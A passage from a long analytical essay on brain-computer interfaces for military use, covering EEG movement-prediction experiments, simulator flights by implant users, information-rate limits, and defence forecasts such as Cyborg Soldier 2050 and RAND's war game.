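At first the red light came on at random. The researchers used the EEG from this stage to train a classifier on each person's readiness potential, comparing the 1.2 seconds before a movement with 1.2 seconds when the person wasn't about to move. From then on, the classifier examined the latest 1.2 seconds of EEG every 10 milliseconds and turned the light red when it detected that a movement was coming. In the last stage, the researchers told participants that the computer was predicting them and asked them to be unpredictable.

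Twelve people took part, but the researchers dropped two after the first stage because their readiness potentials were too weak for the classifier to do much better than chance. A pilot with similarly weak signals might not be able to use this kind of interface. The table gives the average results for the other ten.

| Outcome | Random red light | Detector, participants not told | Detector, participants told |
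|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed before any red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed despite the red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Began to move, then stopped | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Red light, no movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

The detector caught people in the act of moving far more often than would be expected by chance. When they tried to be unpredictable, the shape of the readiness potential and the number of movements that escaped detection stayed the same. Schultze-Kraft allows that longer practice might have made a difference, but on this evidence a pilot couldn't simply learn to hide an intention from the aircraft until it was final.

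To find out how late people could stop, the researchers compared the time of the red light with the first electrical activity in the calf muscle. When the light came on more than 200 milliseconds before that activity, people almost never moved. When it came on later, they couldn't help starting to move but could often stop before pressing the pedal. When it came on later still, they pressed the pedal.

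After the 200-millisecond point, therefore, people could no longer avoid starting the movement. They could still stop it before completion for a while, since a press took about 316 milliseconds from the first muscle activity. In *Beyond the point of no return*, a reply to the study, Deecke and Soekadar (2016) emphasised that people could alter or cancel a movement even after the muscles had become active.

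Schultze-Kraft thinks the delay mostly reflects the time people need to react to the red light, which was also about 200 milliseconds in other experiments. The brain may suppress a movement faster than that. *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping*, from 2020, estimates that suppression takes around 140 milliseconds. *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping*, from August 2025, cites recordings in which activity in a deep brain region peaks 130 to 170 milliseconds after a stop signal. On this reading, people can still change their minds after the readiness potential starts, but at some point they no longer have time to stop the movement.

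The trials in which the light turned red but the person did not move are harder to interpret. Some were probably false alarms, and in others the person had probably started preparing to move and then cancelled. The researchers looked for a second sign of preparation, a drop in certain brain rhythms that arises separately from the readiness potential. A classifier trained on this drop recognised preparation in these trials with 59 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so in at least some of them people had intended to move and then cancelled.

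### What acting early does to the veto

In the game, a detection turned a light red, and the person could respond to it. The naval essay proposes that a detection should move the aircraft. If the Berlin detector had been connected to a weapon, it would have fired every time the light turned red. In the two stages that used the detector, the person didn't move at all after between 43 and 49 per cent of the red lights. Not all of these firings would have been mistakes, because some people would have moved if the light had stayed green, but the weapon would have fired before anyone could tell which ones were.

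The loss of the veto can be stated more exactly. A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to stop, so

latest useful warning = moment of action − time needed to stop.

An interface that makes a weapon fire sooner shortens the time in which a warning could stop the shot by the same amount. Suppose a pilot squeezing a trigger needs 200 milliseconds to stop, and a voice on the radio identifies the target as friendly 250 milliseconds before the weapon would fire. The pilot can just about hold back. If an interface detects the squeeze early and fires 130 milliseconds sooner, the same call comes only 120 milliseconds before firing, which is too late for the pilot to stop.

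Few warnings will arrive within a window of only 130 milliseconds, but few fights will be decided by that window either. With a larger saving, such as the essay's full second, any warning that arrives within that second will come too late.

If the machine instead signaled that it was about to act, as the red light did, and gave the person a chance to object, the person would need about 200 milliseconds to respond, which is more than the 130 that the braking assistant saved. The machine also cannot simply wait until the decision is final. Blankertz and colleagues note that the point of no return probably varies between movements, and that it may be impossible to tell in any single case whether the person has passed it.

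The naval author cites the review to support the case for a faster pilot, but it concludes that "no critical actions should be triggered in this way", because the person would lose the opportunity to reconsider.

Their warning doesn't rule out every use. A car that detects an impending emergency stop could tighten the seat belts, as they suggest, and loosen them if the driver swerves instead.

### False brakes and false shots

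Lowering a detector's threshold lets it react earlier, to fainter signs of movement, but the brain's random activity then causes more false alarms. The researchers in the duel set each person's threshold to catch as many movements as possible in the last second before the movement began. Even so, when they let the detector run without showing the red light, most detections came around the time the muscle became active. The readiness potential may start a second before the movement, but software usually can't detect it reliably until much later.

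Recent work on movement intention doesn't solve this problem. *Fusion of EEG and EMG signals for detecting pre-movement intention*, a 2025 study aimed at improving assistive devices, used recordings from the last half second to two seconds before movement to try to detect that people were about to sit down or stand up. Its participants were healthy people, some with tired muscles, and a few patients with spinal cord injuries. *Improved Automatic Deep Model for Automatic Detection of Movement Intention*, from August 2025, lists earlier systems that reached 70 per cent accuracy with five people and 75 per cent with twelve.

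Results like these may be good enough for a device whose user can correct it, but a detector that monitors the brain all day needs a much lower error rate. The detector in the duel produced a score every 10 milliseconds, or 360,000 an hour. If even one score in 100,000 crossed the threshold by mistake, there would be three or four false alarms an hour.

The braking assistant did somewhat better than that. Science News reported in 2011 that at peak performance it would wrongly slam on the brakes almost twice an hour. In the simulator, a real emergency came about every 30 seconds, so if the assistant caught all of the roughly 120 emergencies in an hour, about 98 per cent of its detections were right. On an ordinary road, someone who drives for an hour a day might face one such emergency a year. At the same rate of false alarms, the car would brake for no reason about 730 times for every real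 emergency. Raja Parasuraman, a neuroscientist who was impressed by the experiment, told Science News that the false alarm rate had to come down before the system could be useful.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what each one costs. Call the benefit of acting early G, the harm of acting wrongly L, and the probability that a detection is right p. Acting early is worthwhile on average only if

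p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (G + L).

If a false brake does a tenth as much harm as a correct early brake does good, the car should brake whenever the detection is more than 9 per cent likely to be right. A false brake can be dangerous, especially with a lorry close behind, but it usually just frightens the driver and delays the car by a few seconds. If a false shot does ten times as much harm as a correct early shot does good, the detection has to be more than 91 per cent likely to be right. These ratios are invented, and the second would be far higher for a missile that could hit an airliner.

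The simulator's 98 per cent would meet even the higher standard. But that figure depended on emergencies that came every half minute and always required the same response. A pilot on patrol may spend hours near vehicles that must not be attacked.

G also has to measure only the benefit of firing 130 milliseconds sooner, because a pilot who waits can still fire. That benefit is small in most engagements, and the smaller it is, the closer the required probability gets to certainty. G could be large enough to justify the risk only where a tenth of a second decides whether a ship is hit, as it might in some missile defence.

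Carmakers had another way to save the driver's reaction time. Scientific American mentioned in 2011 that some cars could already brake by themselves when their sensors detected an imminent collision. That saves the whole 660 milliseconds, and the driver doesn't have to wear a cap with 64 electrodes. People generally accept automatic braking because they don't much mind whether a person or a machine decides to brake, though they do mind when the decision is to fire a weapon.

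## Flying simulators and several drones by brain signals

Flying an aircraft takes far more commands than pressing a brake pedal, and flying several takes even more. Since 2014, a few people have flown simulated aircraft with signals from their brains. Their flights give some idea of how much information a person can send to a machine this way, and how fast.

### Jan Scheuermann's simulator flights

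Jan Scheuermann, who was paralysed from the neck down by a genetic disease, agreed in 2012 to have electrodes implanted in her brain so that she could control a robotic arm. DARPA funded the work through its Revolutionizing Prosthetics programme. She then asked to try flying. According to McGarry's *This Woman Flew an F-35 Simulator with Her Mind* (2015), DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, told a conference in February 2015 that Scheuermann had flown an F-35 fighter simulator.

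*Flight simulation using a Brain-Computer Interface* (Kryger, Wester and colleagues, 2017) is the peer-reviewed account. Scheuermann had two 96-electrode implants in her motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. To find settings that suited her, the researchers varied the aircraft, the view and how strongly the controls responded to her signals over six sessions. By the end, she could fly both a jet and a propeller plane.

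She could raise or lower the nose and bank left or right, she recalls in Sanchez and Miranda's *Taking Neurotechnology Into New Territory*, an account of DARPA's research. The simulator kept the thrust constant, so she didn't have to manage it.

Prabhakar said that Scheuermann was thinking about controlling the aeroplane directly, whereas an ace pilot would think about a joystick. That may well be how it felt, but the researchers had developed the decoder for the robotic arm and adapted two of the arm's directions of movement to steer the plane.

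Kryger and colleagues judged her flying qualitatively, by whether she could perform requested manoeuvres, hold a path and avoid dives, spins and crashes. A later paper by another team reports that she flew through 10 of 11 rings, though the rings were close together on a nearly straight path and the videos suggest that her flight could have been more stable.

Breaking Defense reported that DARPA's Justin Sanchez called her flight "a real wake-up call" at the 2017 conference where officials wanted humans to give orders faster. Surprisingly, a decoder for an arm could also fly a plane. But the experiment only tested whether she could fly, and didn't compare her speed with that of a pilot using a stick.

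### Nathan Copeland and the three aircraft

Nathan Copeland was paralysed in a car accident in 2004. Johns Hopkins APL's timeline *Revolutionizing Prosthetics*, which lists him only as the programme's third participant, dates his operation to 2015. Surgeons placed two implants in his motor cortex to read his intended movements and two in the area that handles touch to send signals back.

In September 2018 Sanchez announced that a user could command three aircraft at once. Defense One's *It’s Now Possible To Telepathically Communicate with a Drone Swarm* (2018) quotes him saying the system sent back "full sensory" signals, and likens the result to a telepathic conversation with several jets.

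A DARPA spokesman, Tim Kilbride, described a more limited demonstration in The Daily Beast's *The Pentagon’s Wild Plan for Mind-Controlled Drones*. Copeland steered a simulated lead aircraft up, down and sideways through hoops in the middle of the screen. Two support aircraft flew in formation with it, and he corrected their sideways course so that they passed through their own hoops, which shifted along the top of the screen. Kilbride mentioned no other controls, so the simulator presumably set the speed of all three aircraft and the height of the support aircraft. Copeland was therefore controlling at most four quantities, or three if the support aircraft moved together.

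Kilbride also separates the two achievements that Sanchez had presented as one. The signals back to the brain came from a single drone, in another phase of the experiment, when a person with an implant like Copeland's felt a sensation that prompted them to steer left or right. This feedback was useful but much more limited than three aircraft relaying what they can see. The date is also uncertain, since Sanchez placed the experiment a "handful of months" before his announcement, while Kilbride dated the three-aircraft trials to between June 2016 and January 2017.

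Kilbride gave no scores, and DARPA doesn't appear to have published the three-aircraft task in a peer-reviewed journal. Juan Gilbert, a University of Florida professor who had organised a race of brain-controlled drones, told The Daily Beast that he knew of no advance that would let one person control several at once. He may not have known about Copeland's trials, but without data he had no way to check.

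### A quadcopter flown by finger movements

The most detailed account of such flights is *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The participant, known as T5, was a 69-year-old man whose spinal injury had left him with only slight twitches in his arms and legs. He had two 96-electrode implants in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand.

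T5 attempted to move his fingers, and a neural network turned the resulting brain activity into the movements of a virtual hand on a screen. The software tracked the thumb in two directions, the index and middle fingers as a pair, and the other two fingers as another pair. In a test where he had to move two of these groups to targets and hold them there, he took 1.58 seconds on average once he was used to it, and completed every trial.

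The researchers then connected the virtual hand to a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. The thumb moved the drone forwards, backwards and sideways, the first pair of fingers moved it up and down, and the second pair turned it. The position of each finger set a speed, and the simulator worked out how to fly the drone at that speed. If a finger was close to its neutral position, the software nudged it the rest of the way so the drone didn't drift when T5 wasn't trying to move it.

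He flew an obstacle course twelve times in one day, taking 222 seconds on average. On his best runs he passed through or around 18 rings in less than three minutes. When the rings appeared at random, he managed 28 in ten minutes. This was slower than on the familiar course, perhaps partly because he had to find each ring and plan a path to it, though the distances may also have differed. Willsey and colleagues thought behavioural factors strongly affected his performance, and that even an able-bodied person using a one-handed controller might have found the task hard.

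T5 complained that pulling down with his little finger sometimes dragged the other fingers with it, so the drone went down and to the left when he wanted only one of those movements. This spoils a turn when flying one drone, but if each finger had controlled a different aircraft, steering one would have pushed another off course.

More electrodes should help with this. The researchers calculated how the strength of the useful signal, compared with the noise, grew as they used more of the channels:

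signal-to-noise ratio = constant × (number of channels)^*m*,

where *m* was between 0.34 and 0.43. Doubling the number of channels therefore improves the ratio by 27 to 35 per cent, and doubling the ratio takes five to eight times as many channels. Modest improvements in the signal can still matter a great deal to the user. Willsey and colleagues cite work on decoding speech in which the projected share of wrong words fell from 23.8 to 8.4 per cent when the number of electrodes went from 128 to 256, and a later system with 256 electrodes made about that many errors or fewer.

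All three volunteers were paralysed and flew only in simulators. In 2021, the APL paper *Optical Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Development* called such implants "fundamentally incompatible" with use by able-bodied soldiers and with long-term use by patients. The claim about patients already looks too pessimistic, since T5 received his implants in 2016 and was still flying with them about seven years later. The claim about soldiers still stands because the implants require surgery.

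### Flying without an implant

R&D World reports optimistically on flying by brain signals without surgery, citing simulator tests in Munich in which seven people steered with EEG. One participant followed eight out of ten target headings to within 10 degrees, and several managed a landing approach in poor visibility. However, holding a heading is a slow task, and the heading result comes from only one of the seven participants.

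The drone race that Gilbert oversaw in April 2016 shows that the commands can be as basic as flipping a switch. Sixteen people wearing EEG headsets flew drones along a ten-yard indoor course. The lead developer explained that the software learned to recognise two states, being relaxed and imagining pushing an object forwards.

EEG users have done more than this with a quadcopter, though not as well as people using their hands. Willsey and colleagues cite an experiment in which EEG users flew through 3.1 rings in four minutes, while able-bodied people with a keyboard flew through 12. The gap varies with the task. In an earlier experiment with a virtual helicopter, people did about as well with EEG as with a keyboard. T5's best runs were faster than the keyboard users' average, but T5 flew a different course, so the comparison doesn't show that an implant is faster than a keyboard.

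There is much less evidence on groups of drones. The most obvious example is NeuroDoctrine's flight of three small drones, but the company has published no test data for the delay it advertises. DARPA hoped to end N3 with a similar demonstration, perhaps with a single drone. Anyone reporting such a demonstration would have to specify whether the person steered each drone separately, because sending "left" to three drones at once is still only one command.

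Israel's defence ministry disclosed work on brain-controlled drones in 2026. Alona Barnea heads a neurotechnology department that was classified until a few weeks before Ynet's article *Flying drones with your eyes*. She says in the article that, with training, the brain can easily learn to issue simple commands such as left, right and forward, but she gives no figures for accuracy or speed.

She wants the technology because, she says, commanders shouldn't have to take their hands off a weapon to control a drone overhead. That has little to do with machine speed, and it is a good reason even if brain signals are slower than a joystick, because a slow command is better than none when both hands are busy. It is also a reason to consider other hands-free controls, and Barnea's department is developing some that use eye muscles or electrodes on the face.

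Barnea sums up the division of labour as "AI executes. Humans decide." She compares it to the navigation app Waze, which she usually follows but ignores when it is wrong. A driver can do that because they can see the road and have time to notice a mistake, but someone following the advice of a drone several miles away may have neither the view nor the time.

### How many bits a command carries

Researchers often compare these systems by information rate, in bits per second, because it accounts for the number of available commands, the errors and the time taken. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Picking one of eight equally likely commands takes three such questions, so it carries three bits.

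If an interface offers *N* commands and recognises the right one with probability *P*, the standard formula is

bits per command = log₂*N* + *P* log₂*P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*) / (*N* − 1)]

information rate = bits per command / seconds per command.

The first term is what a perfect interface would carry. The other two are negative and subtract the information lost to errors.

A hypothetical EEG headset offers nine commands, identifies 94 per cent of them correctly and takes two seconds over each. With perfect accuracy, each command would carry log₂9, or 3.17 bits. Errors reduce this to 2.66 bits per command, or about 1.3 bits per second. At 70 per cent accuracy the rate would fall to 0.7 bits per second, and with random guessing it would be zero.

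The formula assumes that the user needs all nine commands equally often and that errors are spread evenly among the wrong ones. A drone on patrol would break the first assumption. If 90% of commands are "forward" and the other eight are equally likely, each command carries less than 0.8 bits even with a perfect interface, because most of them are predictable.

The formula also weights every mistake equally. Reading "left" as "right" lowers the information rate by the same amount as reading "hold fire" as "fire", so a high rate does not ensure that an interface is safe to connect to a weapon.

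Willsey and colleagues calculated a throughput of 2.60 bits per second for T5's finger movements. That figure measures continuous movement towards targets rather than choices from a menu, so it isn't strictly comparable with the headset's 1.3.

Decoding speech produced the highest rate among these recent results. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, published in 2026, describes a man whose ALS had paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. He used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. The implant decoded his attempts to speak at an average of 56 words a minute. Because English is so predictable, it is commonly estimated to carry about one bit per character. At five characters per word, he was sending a little under 5 bits per second.

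The table compares these rates with ordinary controls, using invented but reasonable speeds for the joystick and the typists.

| Method | Basis | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| EEG headset | Invented: nine commands, 94% correct, one every 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| Implant, finger movements | Willsey and colleagues' measurement | 2.6 |
| Ordinary typist | Invented: 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Implant, attempted speech | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
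| Joystick | Invented: nine positions, 99% correct, two choices a second | 6.1 |
| Fast typist | Invented: 120 words a minute | 10 |

The speech implant already lets someone who can't type communicate faster than an ordinary typist. A healthy soldier would gain less, because a person talking at 150 words a minute conveys more than 12 bits per second, calculated the same way, and needs only a microphone.

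### The estimate of 10 bits per second

Even a much better interface may not far exceed these rates. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Zheng and Meister surveyed a wide range of human activities and found that people typically take in and send information at about 10 bits per second. In the preprint *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), Jiang, a biomedical engineer in Shanghai, explains their argument and applies it to neural interfaces.

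Their measure counts only what changes the outcome of a task. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not count. By this measure, typing, movement, perception and memory are all about equally slow, although they use different senses, muscles and mental abilities.

This similarity is the main reason to think that the limit lies in the brain. If the fingers were what slowed people down, tasks that hardly depend on them should be much faster. Jiang gives the example of a person solving a Rubik's cube. The hands make many fine adjustments, but the solver chooses only a few moves a second, and trained habits, touch and the cube's mechanism take care of the rest. An interface that replaced the hands would still be limited by how fast the solver chooses moves.

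Jiang adds a more speculative argument from evolution. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, but their electrical rhythms have much the same frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles may explain this, because they contract in much the same way in all mammals and need commands to arrive at the right time. If so, a stream of intentions running far ahead of the body would never have been useful. This makes a fast hidden stream less likely but doesn't rule it out.

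A good objection is that all the measurements, as Jiang acknowledges, come from people using ordinary bodies and tools. Someone might form plans faster than they can express them, and an experiment that records only what they express would miss this. How fast people can form plans internally is still an open question.

What counts as information also matters a lot. How hard a pilot pulls the stick changes where the aircraft goes, unlike the force of a typist's keystrokes, which doesn't affect the text. A pilot in a tight turn may therefore be sending more relevant information than a typist, though an autopilot can make many of the pilot's corrections itself.

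Finally, the rate at which a person sends information is different from the delay before they respond. A person who sends 10 bits per second takes longer than a tenth of a second to answer a yes-or-no question, since they first have to see it and decide. An interface could shorten the delay before one urgent command, as the braking assistant did, without raising the rate. The estimate therefore counts against the claim that interfaces will let people communicate much more, but leaves open whether they will let people send a single command slightly sooner.

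If the limit lies in thought, the bottleneck premise is true of only some people. T5 and the man with the speech implant can think much faster than their bodies let them act, so a better interface helps them a great deal. A healthy operator with well-designed controls is already close to 10 bits per second and has little left to gain. An operator who has to go through several menus to control each drone may be well below the limit, but better menus would help too. Jiang reports that Zheng and Meister make the same point half in jest, saying that an implant with a huge number of channels might eventually match a phone call for communicating in words.

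This is also a problem for Elon Musk's version of the argument. He estimated that people communicate at 100 bits per second at most, ten times Zheng and Meister's figure. If they are right, people are even slower than he thinks, but an implant that only added bandwidth would do little to speed them up.

More channels could also make it harder to tell what the user wants. Jiang points out that a better sensor picks up words the person considered and rejected, movements they prepared and cancelled, and feelings they would not have chosen to share. Only the person can confirm which of these they mean. Software that predicts well can reduce the number of confirmations, but confirming becomes the slow step as the interface reads more. Skipping it would be faster but would undermine the preservation premise, since the machine would then be acting on things its user never decided to express.

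### Steering several aircraft and giving them goals

An operator who had to send one of nine commands to each of thirty drones would need a minute with the headset from the earlier example, and about two drones would get the wrong order. A joystick would take 15 seconds if switching between drones took no time. The thirty commands contain 95 bits, so even a flawless interface would need nine and a half seconds if the operator's brain produces 10 bits per second. By then the first drone would have been flying on its last instruction for nine seconds, which is far from machine speed.

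Now suppose that the drones can fly, avoid one another and search an area by themselves. The operator chooses one of 32 areas and one of 32 ways to search it. There are 1,024 possible orders, so each order takes 10 bits, and giving one to the whole group takes about one second. As in Emondi's example of telling a drone where to go, the saving comes from the drones' autonomy.

Jiang's account of language explains why so few bits can be enough. A short sentence can convey a lot because the speaker and the listener already share a language, a history and a situation. Once a commander and a unit have rehearsed a plan, two words can start it. Drones that understood the plan as well as the unit did would also need only two words, but the commander's control would then depend on how well the drones understood the plan.

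Copeland's task lay between these two cases. He steered one aircraft and corrected the sideways course of two others, while the simulator did the rest. Adding 27 aircraft that held formation automatically would look more impressive but require nothing more from the person or the implant. Reports of one person "controlling" a swarm therefore mean little unless they specify how many separate choices the person makes, and how often.

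Giving drones goals also leaves the operator with fewer decisions and more to watch. The operator has to notice when a drone is pursuing its goal in a bad way, and Zheng and Meister's estimate covers perception as well as action. Approving or refusing a strike takes one bit at most. But if judging it properly means taking in 100 bits about the target, the people nearby and the orders in force, that would take ten seconds at their estimated rate, and sending the answer straight from the brain would save only a fraction of a second. It is also unclear whether the operator could fairly be held responsible for what armed drones did in the meantime, which is one reason *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns against the whole approach.

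## Defence forecasts of neurally augmented soldiers

Paralysed patients in simulators have flown the most complicated courses by brain signals. Between 2018 and 2021, three groups of defence analysts, one working for the Pentagon, one for the American research organisation RAND, and one for the British and German defence ministries, tried to forecast what healthy soldiers might do with neural interfaces by the middle of the century. None of their reports is official policy, but they are good evidence of why an armed force might want the technology, because the analysts had to justify it to readers who weren't engineers.

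### Cyborg Soldier 2050

*Cyborg Soldier 2050* (Emanuel, Walper and colleagues, 2019) contains the boldest forecast. Its six authors came from two Army research organisations, the Naval Research Laboratory, the National Defense University, Georgetown University and the Pentagon's research office, which sponsored the year-long study. An Army centre published the study with a disclaimer that its findings are not official policy.

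The study group first ranked nine abilities by how much each would matter on the battlefield. Situational awareness came first, and "virtual (avatar) control", the item closest to operating a machine by thought, came sixth. The group then wrote four case studies on artificial eyes, hearing implants, a network of lights under the skin that controls the muscles, and brain implants that exchange data with machines and with other people. Panels of specialists reviewed the research, and 50 experts at a workshop voted on statements about the future.

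This is a reasonable way to collect opinions but a weak way to predict when an invention will arrive. The case studies describe the devices, but the study, by its own account, "does not focus on the path scientists and engineers will take". It therefore gives dates with little explanation of how engineers would get from an implant for a paralysed patient to one that a healthy pilot would accept.

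The group expected specialised operators, including special forces, pilots, drone crews and intelligence staff, to be using neural implants by 2030. It expected much wider use by 2050, for controlling weapons, communicating and sharing what drones and sensors detect. It considered the brain link the only revolutionary technology of the four and hoped the link would ultimately dispel the fog of war.

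The forecast justifies the brain link with an argument close to the bottleneck premise. According to the forecast, workstations for drones and remote weapons already work, but complicated controls and the limited information they convey hold operators back. An implant, it argues, would give one person faster control of several machines and make soldiers more lethal. It also states that the military would adopt enhancement in general "for the sole purpose of adding a competitive edge to warfighters", which would help them survive.

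Near the end, the paper raises human control as a question for policymakers. It says that American rules of engagement require a human in the loop for lethal actions, which is stricter than the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and asks whether one person with a neural link to several weapons would satisfy that rule. Emondi argues for building the interface to keep commanders involved, whereas in this paper the military wants the interface regardless, and the interface makes the human-in-the-loop rule harder to apply.

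In the case study on muscles, the machine even controls the person. A computer would send pulses of light to a soldier's muscles and "take control of the motions of a warfighter's limbs", so that a novice could perform a skilled task. The authors worry that an enemy might override the system, but the soldier would have given up control of their limbs even if nobody hacked it. The study would probably not have chosen this as one of its four examples if its main concern were keeping people in charge of machines.

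### RAND's war game

RAND's assessment, *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels, 2020), came much closer than the Pentagon's study group to the argument about human control. Its authors were a political scientist who had worked at the Pentagon and the State Department, an engineer, and a specialist in war games. RAND is a non-profit organisation that does much of its research for the US government, but it paid for this assessment from gifts and its own income.

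They start from the hypothesis that AI will make fighting too fast for human decisions. If that is right, they write, a neural interface may be "the only way to have humans remain effectively engaged in decisionmaking in war". They also mention the merger argument, noting that some AI researchers are interested in such interfaces as a way to control AI, and quote Musk's hope that a high-bandwidth link to the brain "maybe solves the control problem".

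In a war fought at machine speed, the authors write, integrating people with machines would be "the central strategic advantage". Later they question whether the interface would preserve human judgement. Even if it let people decide fast enough, they are unsure the time available would allow "reasonable moral and ethical judgment".

RAND ran a one-day game in July 2018 to find out how soldiers would use the technology. Some of the players were researchers and managers who knew about neuroscience and military technology. The others were serving and former officers and military experts, many with experience of fighting in cities. They all played for the United States, and two RAND analysts played the enemy in the last stage. The table shows the tools the players could use.

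| Tool | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Human-machine decisions | Faster targeting and decisions to use weapons | More information on threats; brain data that improves AI |
| Direct control of machines | Basic commands | Complex commands, despite distractions |
| Communication between people | Basic commands | Complex plans, shared with headquarters |
| Monitoring | Workload and stress of one's own troops | Mental states at a distance, including the enemy's |
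| Mental enhancement | Less stress, more alertness | Changes to emotional state |
| Physical enhancement | Greater strength, better senses | Automatic drug delivery, pain relief |
| Training | Faster learning | Implanted knowledge |

RAND placed these tools on a timeline from 2030 to 2050, but noted that the timeline was meant to support the game and did not assess the technology's maturity. Its dates are therefore not predictions in the way those in *Cyborg Soldier 2050* are.

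Each player received three poker chips for each tool, too few to use the same tool for every function, and a mat divided into six military functions: command and control, intelligence, firing weapons, movement, protection, and keeping the force supplied and supported. For each function, players could place chips for a first and second choice, or leave the space empty if ordinary equipment would do. The group then compared its choices, and the two analysts playing the enemy explained how they would exploit them.

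In the first scenario, taken from a Marine Corps manual, the players had to clear a building. Apart from the neural tools, they had only equipment current at the time. They saw the task mostly as an information problem, because a leader has to find civilians and enemies and keep track of a team that can barely see or hear. One player said the leader would "need to know who is really scared, or dead" without spending time talking. The players had some debate about whether an interface would be much better than a radio for reporting where people were. They hardly mentioned robots, and many of those with operational experience insisted that a human would still carry the rifle, because shooting required judgement and accountability.

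In the second scenario, an enemy ambushed the unit and the players had to evacuate a casualty. RAND adapted this from the same manual and a first-hand account of the battle of Fallujah, and added technology it expected around 2040, including lethal autonomous AI, drone swarms and advanced electronic warfare. The players now wanted to coordinate several aircraft and ground robots and to treat the wounded. One suggested that transferring medical expertise through the interface could turn any combat medic into a surgeon. This suggestion relies on the same dubious idea of downloading skills as the naval essay.

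Across the two scenarios, players favoured the tools for human-machine decisions, direct control and physical enhancement. They thought direct brain-to-brain communication could be the most transformative use, but it carried the greatest risks and might not be ready by 2040. They rarely chose mental enhancement or training, perhaps because the scenarios were too short for fatigue or long-term learning to matter.

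These choices are weaker evidence for the value of neural interfaces than they seem. A player had 21 chips and at most 12 places to put them, and the rules as RAND describes them set no penalty for surgery, weight or errors, so there was little reason to leave a space empty. The game shows what players would like to do if the tools worked, but they might have been just as happy to do it with better radios and software. The players stressed that everything depended on how reliable the devices were in combat, and RAND warns against overinterpreting a single game.

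RAND set its game in urban infantry combat because it expected infantry to be the most sceptical users, so tools that were useful even there would probably be useful elsewhere. Though sensible for testing usefulness, this setting was a poor test of the claim about machine speed because people clear buildings at a human pace. A game about missile defence would have tested that claim better. The enemy's automated weapons did lead players to raise the bottleneck premise by asking whether an interface could overcome the time people need to decide, but they did not settle the question.

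### What the players feared

The analysts playing the enemy pointed first to jamming. A neural interface has to detect very weak electrical signals, and Russia has electronic warfare equipment even in its smallest units. A shielded helmet might help, but it would be heavy and could restrict the soldier's view. Participants therefore wanted units to keep secure radios and practise traditional navigation, in case the interface failed.

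Hacking was more alarming, since an enemy who got into a device that writes to the brain might confuse or distress the soldier using it. In the extreme case, false signals to the motor cortex could make soldiers fire on their own side, though RAND thought this would be difficult in the near term. RAND also considered the risk that an enemy could learn about soldiers' mental states by intercepting signals.

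Some of the dangers came from the soldiers' own side. Senior officers who can watch a drone's video feed are already tempted to direct troops in the field themselves, and those who do are nicknamed "tactical generals". If they could also read soldiers' moods or thoughts, they might bypass the squad leader who knows the soldiers personally. This would give generals more control over people rather than machines, and leave the people closest to the fight with less control.

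RAND also worried about responsibility. Investigators can try to trace an unlawful strike through the steps that led to it, but if several people and an AI exchanged thoughts instantly before firing, it might be impossible to tell who made the mistake. An interface could therefore put more humans in the loop and still leave nobody clearly accountable, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants human control for moral or legal reasons.

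### The British and German study

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021) is a joint study by the ministry's think tank (the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre) and the German armed forces' planning office. According to the Bundeswehr's *Human Augmentation*, the two had worked on it since 2019. Swedish and Finnish defence research agencies supported them. The British government's website lists the study under "guidance" but says it does not represent official policy or strategy.

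The study covers drugs, genetics, exoskeletons and gut bacteria as well as brain interfaces. It identifies factors that might speed up or hinder each development, sets out a range of scenarios reaching to 2050, and assesses the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in each. It describes brain interfaces as among the most transformative technologies but still immature, and warns that this could change quickly. Some of its most practical advice is about sleep, nutrition and hydration, which it suggests armed forces could tailor to each person for large gains at fairly low cost.

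In the foreword, two generals describe the main challenge as "establishing advantage in this field" without compromising the values and freedoms of their societies. They treat values as a limit on what the armed forces may do to win, not as the reason for the technology. The executive summary similarly argues that countries may have to adopt augmentation or surrender influence and security to those that do.

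The summary calls humans "the weakest link" in war and describes augmentation as the "binding agent" between people and machines. It predicts that the side that best combines human and machine abilities will win. Unlike the authority premise, this argument supports keeping people in the fight only as long as they contribute something machines can't.

The authors also recommend thinking of the person as "a platform", and point out that armed forces monitor their vehicles, ships and aircraft more closely than their people. They mean this as a call to take better care of soldiers, and it may well have that effect. But a person normally commands a platform, so the word doesn't suggest much concern about who is in charge.

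Commentary on these studies often makes the same argument. UK Strategic Command's *MOD's Universal Soldier* (2021) says that those who can use augmentation will have an advantage over those who cannot or will not, and warns of being "left behind". Small Wars Journal's *Forging the Future Soldier* (2026) discusses exoskeletons, genetic engineering and cyborgs as matters of "strategic advantage". The desire for an edge and the willingness to alter soldiers to get it do not depend on AI. Fighters have long used amphetamines and opioids for the same purpose, as the Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* notes.

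The generals also state as fact that potential adversaries won't follow the same ethical rules, but Emanuel and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had verified adversaries' attitudes.

### How the dates have fared

American officers have written similar forecasts at their staff colleges, including Moore's 2013 paper. Vahle (2020), in *Opportunities and Implications of Brain-Computer Interface Technology*, opens with a mission set on 3 June 2040. A fighter pilot takes off from the Philippine island of Luzon with three drones. A fibre-optic link to his brain combines the aircraft's sensor data into a clear mental picture, and an AI decodes his intentions and gives the drones their tasks. He had graduated from college, completed pilot training and joined his unit in the previous three weeks. A virus had made his neurons respond to light, and the interface had uploaded the knowledge and experience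 that pilots normally take years to acquire.

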